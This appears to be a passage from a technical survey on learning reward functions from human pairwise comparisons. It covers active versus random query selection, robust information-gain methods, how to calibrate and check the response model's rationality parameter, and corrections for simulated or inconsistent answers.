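*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) examines when actively chosen queries beat random ones. Its example is a person deciding which of two patients should receive a kidney, given features such as years on the waiting list and number of dependants. People are not always consistent in such choices. In an earlier study that the paper cites, participants saw some comparisons repeatedly over ten sessions, and for certain comparisons they gave a different answer from their usual one 10% to 18% of the time.

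Each condition had 50 simulated respondents, with 3 to 15 features and 5 to 50 comparisons. The learner assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of the features. It chose queries at random, by information gain, or by picking the comparison closest to its current dividing line between the two answers. The score was the share of 1,000 new comparisons for which the learner predicted the right choice.

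| What violates the assumptions | Where active choice helped | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences change partway through | 5 features: information gain overtook random queries within 10 to 20 comparisons of some changes | 10 features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons: often no better than random, or worse |
| Respondent uses if-then rules | Many features: information gain slightly ahead after 30 comparisons | Few features: no better than random, or worse |
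| Features interact | Few interactions | Accuracy fell as interactions increased |
| Respondent uses features the learner cannot see | Few hidden features | The lead shrank as more were hidden |
| Noise in comparing the two patients | Information gain ahead even with heavy noise | The dividing-line rule lost its lead in heavy noise |
| Noise in the weights themselves | Very low noise | Nearly every other level |

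The way the noise scales can explain the difference between the last two rows. Noise in the comparison has a fixed size, so a learner can get more reliable answers by offering patients who differ more. If the respondent's weights vary from one question to the next, the noise grows with the difference between the patients, so exaggerating that difference doesn't make the question easier.

When preferences change, an active learner has already chosen questions based on answers that no longer apply. Keswani and colleagues suggest discarding or down-weighting early answers, but to do this the experimenter has to know in advance that those answers are unstable.

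When the model class was wrong, actively chosen queries mostly performed about as well as random ones, but in the gambling simulations they did clearly worse. Differences in scoring may explain some of this gap. Keswani and colleagues counted only whether the predicted choice was right, while Sloman and colleagues also penalised misplaced confidence.

A more flexible class of candidate rewards can help. When Park and Collins fitted a linear reward to their simulated users' answers, the error levelled off above 10%, even with their best rule for choosing queries. The error kept falling when they used a more flexible Gaussian process instead.

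Experimenters should include a random baseline even if they trust their model. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared active and random selection of preference data for training language models, with the same budget for each, and found random selection hard to outperform.

### Mixing in random queries

The simplest remedy is to draw a fixed share η of the queries at random from the situations that arise in use and choose the rest by information gain. Each situation is then at most 1/η times as common in use as among the queries. With η = 0.2, the factor in the bound of Tang and colleagues is at most 5.

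Random queries alone barely change the estimate, however. In the layover example, making 20% of the queries random raises the inferred hourly cost only from 0.125 to 0.129, because the answers about eight-hour layovers still dominate the fit. The learner also has to weight each answer by how common the situation is in use, divided by how common it is among the queries. This gives one-hour layovers a weight of 5 and eight-hour layovers a weight of 0.12, which brings the estimate back to about 0.29.

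The drawback is a less stable estimate, because only about nine of the 50 queries would concern one-hour layovers, and those nine would largely determine the result. But the same nine answers can also show that the response model is wrong, since the learner predicts that the traveller will choose the nonstop flight 53% of the time and she chooses it 73% of the time.

Sloman and colleagues recommend adding exploratory queries but did not test this, and Keswani and colleagues compared only fully active learners with fully random ones. The case for mixing active and random queries in reward learning is therefore based on the mathematics and on how well random queries did in these simulations.

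### Asking easy questions

Easy questions, unlike mixing, have been tested in a user study. Information gain already favours them, and *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) argues that this is necessary for good performance as well as convenient for the person. In simulations and a user study, Bıyık and colleagues found that choosing questions by information gain made the questions easier and reward learning faster. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) uses a response model that puts more emphasis on reliable answers, and constructs new queries to suit that model instead of picking them from a list.

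The method adds no cost for a learner that already computes information gain. Catanach and Das provide a way to calculate what happens when the response model is wrong about which questions are easy. Their expected generalised information gain takes the average over the true rewards and answers, while the learner keeps updating with its own model:

$$\text{EGIG}(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{true } R,\,q}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(R \mid q, Q)}{P(R)}\right]$$

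A negative value means that the question leaves the learner worse informed on average than its prior did. For the inattentive traveller, who gets 40% of wide pairs and 10% of close pairs wrong, the values are as follows:

| Pair | Gain the learner expects | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Wide (gap of 3) | 0.72 bits | −0.80 bits |
| Close (gap of 1) | 0.16 bits | 0.40 bits |

The learner selects the questions that mislead it. Nobody knows the true response model in a real project, so Catanach and Das suggest computing the measure for a set of plausible ones. An experimenter could use the respondents from a crossed test as this set and avoid any question whose value is negative for several of them. This multiplies the computation by the number of respondents. Catanach and Das tested the measure only on engineering problems (a spring system and a model of an F-16 aircraft).

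### Worst-case information gain

Another approach is to plan for the worst response model within some distance of the assumed one. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, imagine an opponent who may change the joint probabilities of rewards and answers to make a query as uninformative as possible. A limit on the average KL divergence from the learner's model restricts how much the opponent can change. For a query with a finite list of answers, the resulting worst-case gain is

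$$I_\alpha(Q) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha - 1}\,\log_2 \sum_q \Big(\sum_R P(R)\,P(q \mid Q, R)^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}$$

Here α lies between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with the α in the gambling example. A lower value means less trust in the model, and as α approaches 1 the formula becomes ordinary information gain. For α near 1, it is approximately the ordinary gain minus a penalty for queries whose information varies a lot from one answer to another. The learner also updates more cautiously, by raising the likelihood to the power α:

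$$P_\alpha(R \mid q, Q) \propto P(R)\,P(q \mid Q, R)^{\alpha}$$

When the list of answers is short and the set of candidates is finite, as in AIRD, the learner can compute both formulas exactly. Otherwise it has to estimate the gain by sampling. Abdulsamad and colleagues show that maximising such an estimate often leads to poor queries, so they draw queries from a probability distribution that favours high estimates.

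The method was tested on linear regression and on A/B testing, where the experimenter divides 100 people between two versions of a product. In A/B testing, lowering α from 1 to 0.115 cut the error with optimal queries from 0.106 to 0.071. In linear regression, the largest cut was only from 0.257 to 0.247. Neither test involved preferences, and the experimenter has to choose α before seeing any data.

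With the inattentive traveller, discounting all answers makes the learner less confident but would not correct its mistaken belief about which questions are easy. At α = 0.5, a wide pair is worth 0.49 bits and a close pair 0.08, so the learner still asks only about wide pairs. The same is true for every α, because under the learner's model an answer about a close pair is a noisier version of an answer about a wide one. After three answers, the regret is still 0.35. The log loss falls from 1.48 to 0.87, but this is still worse than the 0.69 of a learner that asks nothing.

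### Information gain from generalised Bayesian inference

Barlas and colleagues replace the likelihood with a loss function ℓ, which measures how badly a candidate reward accounts for an answer. The updated probabilities, called the Gibbs posterior, are

$$P_\omega(R \mid q, Q) \propto P(R)\,e^{-\omega\,\ell_R(q)}$$

where the learning rate ω sets how much each answer counts. If ℓ is the negative log-likelihood, this is the same update as in the worst-case method, with ω in place of α. The rule for choosing queries is different:

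$$\text{GEIG}(Q) = \sum_q \pi(q)\;\text{KL}\big(P_\omega(R \mid q, Q)\,\|\,P(R)\big), \qquad \pi(q) \propto \sum_R P(R)\,e^{-\omega\,\ell_R(q)}$$

The learner averages the change in its beliefs over the possible answers, giving less weight to answers that fit its candidates poorly, since these may be errors.

In one of the paper's four tests, a simulated person chooses between two baskets of goods, and the learner has ten questions to find out their preferences. With ω = 0.6, the learner's prediction error was low when the model was right, when the answers contained outliers and when the assumed noise was wrong. Among the robust acquisition formulas in this section, only the paper's formula has a published test on preferences.

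The paper's best results on other problems came from a different loss, score matching, which needs the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the answer. A choice between two flights has no such gradient, so reward learners that ask for comparisons must use the weakened likelihood. In the drug-trial test with ω = 0.2 and a wrong model, the weakened likelihood performed worse as more data arrived. The robust method learned more slowly than the standard one in that test when the model was right. Few methods exist for choosing ω before any data are available.

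Abdulsamad and colleagues compared the two formulas on A/B testing at seven settings of α below 1. Their worst-case formula had the lower average error at all seven, though the differences were small and the comparison covers only one problem.

### Aiming queries at what the reward leaves unspecified

A poor prior can also misdirect queries. When a robot starts from demonstrations, the person giving them may have focused on keeping a cup away from a laptop and forgotten about bystanders. The robot can then be confident but wrong about bystanders, and use its first queries to correct the error.

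Merker and colleagues correct the prior before the first query. They approximate the belief about the feature weights w, as learned from the demonstrations, by a Gaussian distribution and then edit it:

$$P(w) \propto \exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(w-\mu)^{\top}\Lambda\,(w-\mu)\big)$$

Here μ is the mean and Λ is the precision, which is high where the robot is confident. For features that the person demonstrated well, the robot keeps both values. For underspecified features, it sets both to zero, which makes the prior flat. For features that seem irrelevant, it sets the mean to zero and raises the precision according to a language model's estimate of how likely each is to be irrelevant. Ordinary information gain then selects queries about the underspecified features, because the robot is most uncertain about those.

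In simulation, the corrected prior increased the reward after five queries by an average of 13.0% over the uncorrected prior, and the largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries. In the user study, the corrected prior and the explanations each improved the inferred reward (p < 0.001 for both), and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. Participants also found questions easier to answer with an explanation.

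This evidence supports correcting the prior, not the response model, because the simulated people answered according to the learner's response model. In the user study, the researchers told the robot which feature was underspecified. In actual use, the robot would have to infer this from the demonstrations, and a mistake would erase something the person had taught it correctly.

The explanations also have a drawback. In simulations with one underspecified feature, the reward peaked after a few queries and then declined. Answers about bystanders alone don't show how to balance bystanders against the laptop, so the robot kept increasing the weight on bystanders relative to the laptop. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the explanation to other features as the robot learns, but they have not yet tested when to do so.

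## Calibrating and checking the model with the human answers available

Even a project without a user study often has some human answers, from a published dataset or the first days of real use. Researchers can use these to estimate parts of the response model they would otherwise have to guess, but only if they have other information to determine what the answers alone cannot.

### What answers alone cannot settle

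The flights at equal prices showed that answers cannot separate β from the gap in reward, because they depend on the product of the two. A careful traveller with a mild preference looks the same as a careless one with a strong preference.

A bias can be confused with the reward in a similar way. Suppose a booking site always lists flight A first, and a traveller with β = 1 picks A 88% of the time, which gives log-odds of 2. She may prefer A by 2 points, or she may be indifferent and favour whatever comes first. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) adds a position term b to the Bradley-Terry model. The log-odds of picking A are the reward gap plus b when A comes first, and the gap minus b when it comes second. If she picks A 50% of the time when it is second, the gap and b are both 1.

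Swapping the order works because the experimenter assumes that she does not care about a flight's position on the screen. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that some such assumption is always necessary. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, a function that turns any reward into behaviour and so contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. So behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward, even if the learner knows what the person would do in every situation. Whatever the learner then does, its regret under some reward will be at least half the largest possible.

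One might hope to escape by choosing the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this favours useless ones. For example, the person might have a reward of 0 for everything and a planner that always produces the observed behaviour. Or they might perfectly maximise a reward that gives a point for each thing they in fact do. Both explanations take only a few lines of code beyond a description of the behaviour. A realistic account is longer because it has to specify the strength of every bias, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. (This last step is an argument, not a proof.)

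Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also gives an account about as simple as the original. In the Boltzmann formula, β = −1 with a gap of −1 predicts the same 73% as β = 1 with a gap of 1. Reward learners exclude the negative version by requiring β to be positive, which assumes that people usually choose what they like. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because observation alone cannot establish it. They still hope that, with a few such assumptions, the rest can be learned from data.

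### What can anchor the model

The most direct way to calibrate the model is to use a task whose reward the experimenter knows. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, participants learned the rewards of a delivery game before comparing routes. The researchers then multiplied those rewards by a range of constants and kept the constant that best predicted the answers. Since scaling the reward is equivalent to scaling β, that constant is an estimate of β. Ghosal and colleagues also calibrated on known rewards. The method assumes that people answer as reliably for an assigned reward as for their own.

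Repeating a query measures inconsistency even when the reward is unknown. Someone with a 73% chance of picking flight A gives the same answer twice with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or 0.61. If 73% of travellers always pick A and the rest always pick B, everyone repeats their answer. Repeated queries can therefore distinguish inconsistent individuals from people who disagree with each other. The repeat should come long after the original question, so that people don't answer from memory. Repeated queries still reveal only the product of β and the reward gap.

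Published choice data is the easiest source of human answers to obtain. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) cites work on training language models in which annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. Two people who each make mistakes at rate e disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). If all pairs were equally hard and all disagreement came from mistakes, the error rate would be about 13% to 25%. Some of the disagreement probably reflects different tastes, which would make the error rate lower. An error rate estimated from choices between chatbot replies may also be wrong for choices between flights.

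The first answers after deployment come from the system's intended users, answering real queries about their own preferences. Their rewards are unknown, but a price on a known scale can replace a known reward. If Alice picks the daytime flight 73% of the time at equal prices and 50% of the time when it has a surcharge of 1, the surcharge has lowered her log-odds by 1, so her β is 1 on the price scale. But these users depend on the system while its model is still uncertain.

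### Fitting the model and checking it

The experimenter fits the model to some of the answers and checks its predictions on the rest. The answers should be split by person, since a model tested on people whose answers it was fitted to will look more accurate than it is.

The first check is the log loss on the held-out answers, which is 0.69 for a model that always guesses 50%. The second is a reliability table, which bins answers by their predicted probability and compares the predictions in each bin with people's actual answers. The experimenter should repeat both checks for each type of query and each size of reward gap, because errors in different groups can cancel out.

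Consider the inattentive traveller, who gets 10% of close pairs (gap of 1) and 40% of wide pairs (gap of 3) wrong. With equal numbers of each and plenty of data, the best-fitting β is 0.30:

| Pair | Predicted share correct | Actual share correct | Log loss | Lowest possible log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 57% | 90% | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Wide | 71% | 60% | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The overall log loss is 0.64, which equals the expected log loss under the fitted model's own probabilities. Fitting β by maximum likelihood makes these two numbers equal on the fitting data for any respondent, so their agreement is no evidence that the formula is right. The split by gap shows that the questions the model predicts to be harder were in fact easier.

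With few answers per group, a reliability table can detect only large errors. If the true share in a group is 75%, the observed share has a standard error of 9 percentage points with 25 answers and 4 points with 100. In the example, 25 answers would make the difference on close pairs obvious, but not the difference on wide pairs.

Last, the experimenter looks for patterns that no candidate reward could explain. They code each answer as 0 or 1, subtract the predicted probability, and average the differences by screen position, time taken and number of questions already answered. If an average clearly differs from zero, the response model is missing something.

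Another test is to look for cycles, in which a person picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Under the Boltzmann formula, these sometimes occur. With reward gaps of 1 between neighbouring options and β = 1, a cycle in one direction or the other appears in 13% of triples. The formula makes the two directions equally likely for any rewards and any β, so if one is clearly more common, changing the reward or β cannot account for it.

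### How many answers β requires

For n independent answers about pairs with a known gap Δ, the standard error of the estimated β is approximately

$$\text{SE}(\hat\beta) \approx \frac{1}{\Delta\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

Small gaps reveal little because β barely affects the answers. Very large gaps also reveal little because people almost never make a mistake. For β = 1 the best gap is about 2.4:

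| Gap | Share correct | Standard error, 20 answers | Standard error, 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.55 | 0.25 |

Twenty answers at a gap of 1 give a 95% interval for β of roughly 0 to 2, which is no better than the range of 0.5 to 2 from published error rates. A hundred answers narrow the interval to 0.56 to 1.44. This is still slightly too wide to determine Alice's booking at a surcharge of 0.7, because the booking changes at a β of about 1.4. A hundred answers at a gap of 2.4 give an interval of 0.70 to 1.30, which is narrow enough to determine the booking.

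The best gap is 2.4 divided by β, so choosing it requires already knowing β. With only 20 answers at a gap of 2.4, there is an 18% chance that none are mistakes, in which case the best-fitting β is infinite. Asking ten questions at a gap of 1 and ten at 2.4 lowers that chance to 2%, and the estimate of β then has a standard error of 0.40. A prior on β prevents infinite estimates.

The formula also assumes that everyone has the same β. If β varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.5, an estimate of its average from five people has a standard error of at least 0.22, however many questions each person answers. Recruiting more people then helps more than asking each person more questions.

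### A separate β for each person

When several people answer, the learner can choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. The method of Barnett and colleagues for doing so requires every teacher's β in advance. Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate it. Suppose item j is better than item i, and let P be the probability that a teacher wrongly prefers i. Then

$$\hat\beta = \ln\left(\frac{1}{P} - 1\right) = \beta\,\big(U(j) - U(i)\big)$$

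where U is the utility, or reward, of an item. Dividing by the gap gives the true β if the gap is known. If it is not, asking every teacher about the same pair still puts all the estimates on one scale. For example, a teacher who is right 88% of the time has an estimate of 2, and one who is right 73% of the time has an estimate of 1. The first teacher's β is therefore twice the second's, whatever the gap.

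Freedman and colleagues tested this on two simulated teachers with β values of 0.01 and 1. After 1,000 steps of random actions, they rescaled the estimates so that the larger was 1. Over 100 simulations, the mean squared error was 0.061, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25. That is accurate enough to distinguish a nearly random teacher from a fairly reliable one, but probably not to distinguish two similar teachers.

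Their main experiment shows why individual estimates are useful. A program recommends conferences to a student. At each step it can either make a recommendation or ask one of three professors, whose β values are 0, 0.01 and 50, which kind of paper is more relevant. The program earned more reward and learned the utilities more accurately when it could choose the professor than when it got one at random. However, it was given each β at the start.

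The estimate also assumes that all the teachers share one reward. Suppose two travellers both have β = 1, but one prefers the daytime flight by 1 point and the other by 0.3. The method will rate the second as less than a third as reliable, when she only cares less about which flight she takes. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimated rationality could correlate with education or cultural background, which would lead the learner to ask some groups too rarely.

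### Learning the curve from reward gap to probability

Fitting β stretches or compresses the Boltzmann curve without changing its form. With more data, the experimenter can estimate the form too. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, assumes only that the probability of picking an option never falls as its advantage over the other grows, and that swapping the two options swaps their probabilities.

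The method starts with the usual logistic curve and fits a rating to each option. It then holds the ratings fixed and fits a new curve by isotonic regression, which finds the curve closest to the data that never decreases. Suppose that, at rating gaps of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, people pick the better option 60%, 75%, 70% and 90% of the time, with equal numbers of answers at each gap. Because the curve cannot drop from 75% to 70%, the algorithm pools those two groups and gives both 72.5%. Straight lines connect the resulting points. The method can then refit the ratings with the new curve and repeat. If the experimenter already knows the gaps, as in a calibration task, one isotonic fit is enough.

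Each round fits the training data at least as well as the last, but too many rounds cause overfitting, so Yamasaki chooses the number of rounds by cross-validation, which tests each choice on data left out of the fit. In simulations where the true curve was not logistic, the method often improved predictions, and a single round of curve fitting was usually best. The method also improved many predictions of football, baseball and tennis results. Yamasaki did not test it on people's answers to a reward learner's queries.

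A fitted curve can assign a probability of exactly 0 to an answer, which would let one surprising answer eliminate the true reward. Assuming that a fixed share of answers is random prevents this. Christiano and colleagues assume 10%. The curve also can't represent people who do worse on easier questions. For the inattentive traveller, isotonic regression would average her 90% accuracy on close pairs with her 60% on wide ones and predict 75% for both. This is better than the Boltzmann fit, but it still doesn't capture that her answers about close pairs are more reliable.

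### Methods that need no curve

Some methods avoid the curve by using only which option wins more often. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) improves a policy directly, without learning a reward. At each step it makes a small random change to the policy, generates behaviour from the old and new versions, and collects answers on which is better. If most answers favour the new version, the policy moves in the direction of the change; otherwise it moves in the opposite direction. The method assumes that people are more likely to prefer behaviour with a higher reward, but makes no assumption about how much more likely.

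They compared it with ZPG, an earlier method that uses an assumed logistic curve to work out the size of each difference. Simulated respondents followed either that curve or a linear one, in which the probability rises in a straight line until it reaches 1. These are the average final scores on two simulated robots:

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
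|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

Sign-SZPO lost about 50 points when the curve changed, while ZPG lost about 250 on one robot and 390 on the other. ZPG did slightly better when its assumption was right. The experiments used one comparison per step, so there was no majority to take. All the answers were synthetic.

An active reward learner that discards the curve has no answer probabilities, so it cannot compute expected information gain. It also doesn't know the size of a preference, so it cannot decide whether a daytime flight is worth a surcharge. Majority voting also uses many answers. A vote among three independent people who are each right 73% of the time is right 82% of the time. One term in Zhang and Ying's error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of votes, so halving that term takes 16 times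 as many votes. Such methods suit problems where the aim is to find good behaviour and comparisons are plentiful.

### Correcting simulated answers with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference combines many simulated answers with a small number of human ones. Let Z be a human answer and g the simulated answer to the same query. With L queries that have both and U further queries that have only a simulated answer, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate of the average human answer as

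$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{j=L+1}^{L+U} g_j \;+\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big(Z_i - \lambda g_i\big)$$

Suppose simulated travellers choose the daytime flight in 85% of 2,000 queries. On 100 other queries, the simulated share is 84% and the human share is 73%, a gap of 11 points. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 85% minus 11 points, or 74%. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the simulation is biased, because the human answers provide a measure of the bias and the formula subtracts it.

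How much this helps depends on how well the simulation predicts individual answers. With the best λ and unlimited simulated answers, the variance falls by a share equal to the squared correlation between human and simulated answers. If both answers are equally common, a language model that agrees with people 67% of the time has a correlation with them of about 0.34, so 100 human answers give the same precision as about 113 would without the simulation. With a correlation of 0.8, they would match about 278. Setting λ = 1 with the language model would raise the variance 32% above that of the human answers alone, so the experimenter should tune λ.

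The same correction works for training a reward model. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) applies it to the training loss, using the true labels to estimate the error that synthetic labels introduce. For a reward learner, the loss would be the negative log-probability of each answer under a candidate reward. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a related correction to train image generators on many synthetic preferences and few human ones. The method did better than training on uncorrected synthetic preferences, especially when these differed most from human preferences, and remained competitive with training on human preferences alone.

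This removes the bias in the simulated answers, but not errors in the formula that interprets them. If the learner assumes Boltzmann answers and people do not give them, even perfectly corrected data can lead it to the wrong reward. Frauen and colleagues, who rank chatbots, avoid this problem by defining the score directly from the answer probabilities, for example as a chatbot's average chance of beating the others, without assuming a particular formula for those probabilities. A machine-learning model or a language-model judge predicts the probabilities, and human answers correct the resulting scores.

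Their method makes two assumptions about which comparisons get human answers. The first is that whether a comparison gets an answer may depend on recorded information, such as the prompt, but not on what the answer would have been. This can fail if people skip questions they find hard. The second is that every comparison has some chance of getting a human answer, which fails if the learner always asks the query with the highest information gain. Drawing a fixed share of queries at random satisfies the second assumption, as long as the experimenter weights the answers by their chance of selection.

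### Changing how people answer

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* instead tests ways to make people's answers fit the model. Most of the experiments target one of two models of how people compare clips, based on either partial return (the reward earned within a clip) or regret (how far the clip departs from the best decisions). A follow-up in a game with random outcomes targets regret or a third model, based on the change in expected return, which adds to the partial return any improvement in position between the clip's start and its end. The table shows whether each intervention made people's answers fit the intended model better than a control group's answers did. It leaves out the follow-up.

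| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display each clip's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Better | Better |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Better | Better |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 10 | Better | No meaningful change |
| Reword the question | 9 | Slightly better | No significant change |

Displaying the numbers is only a proof of concept, since the experimenter must already know the reward to calculate them. Regret may have failed to transfer because participants were tired from learning a difficult calculation and then a new game. They reported worse focus than those who had learned partial return.

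Rewording the question takes almost no effort. One group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?", to encourage judgements by partial return. But wording can have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random outcomes, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where a path would leave them. The answers moved significantly towards the regret model instead.

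Answers can fit the model better while revealing less about what the person wants. In one experiment, participants who learned to calculate partial return followed that model more closely, but the reward inferred from their answers was worse than the control group's. The researchers attribute this to the model itself, since answers based on partial return can lack information that the learner needs. Anyone who checked only log loss would have judged the training a success.

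The interventions aim to change how people express a reward, not the reward. The experiments could distinguish the two because participants had learned a fixed reward. If a traveller were answering from her own preferences, it would be hard to tell whether training had clarified her answers or replaced her judgement with a rule. The paper cites evidence that annotators sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their answers will shape a system, and suggests treating preference answers as survey measurements. On that view no wording is neutral, so it makes sense to test several. Training people to apply a formula is harder to justify without separate evidence that the formula captures what they care about.

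### When a calibration stops holding

A calibration describes particular people answering particular questions. If β has a standard deviation of 0.5 across travellers, even a perfect estimate of the average will typically be off by about 0.5 for the next traveller. The experimenter can use the calibrated distribution of β as a prior for each new person and update it as that person answers questions.

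A new type of query needs its own calibration, because a β fitted to untimed comparisons gives little information about hurried demonstrations. The β that fits can also change within one type of query when the options change. For example, two flights on a short list are easier to compare than two with a page of conditions each, though the reward gap may be the same.

It is easier to overlook that the learner chooses its own queries, which may differ from those in the calibration set. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, design a learner that concentrates on near-ties, where it cannot yet tell which option is better, and neglects pairs with a clear winner even if the size of the gap is very uncertain. A calibration set of random pairs may contain few near-ties, so the experimenter would have hardly checked the model on most of the queries this learner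 makes. If people cannot notice differences below some threshold, for example, a model that omits the threshold would be wrong mainly on those queries.

The learner's answers would also be slow to correct β. At a gap of 0.2, 100 answers leave a standard error of 1.0 in β. Information gain can instead favour wide pairs, as it did with the inattentive traveller. Either way, the calibration set should include queries that the learner would choose, which the experimenter can find by first running the learner on simulated answers.

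After deployment, the experimenter can keep checking the model on a random sample of queries. Suppose the model predicts people's choices in 50 such queries, giving its predictions an average probability of 80%. If the model is well calibrated, about 40 predictions should be correct, with a standard deviation of at most 2.8 if the answers are independent. If only 31 are correct, the shortfall is more than three standard deviations, and the experimenter should refit the model before relying on its probabilities.
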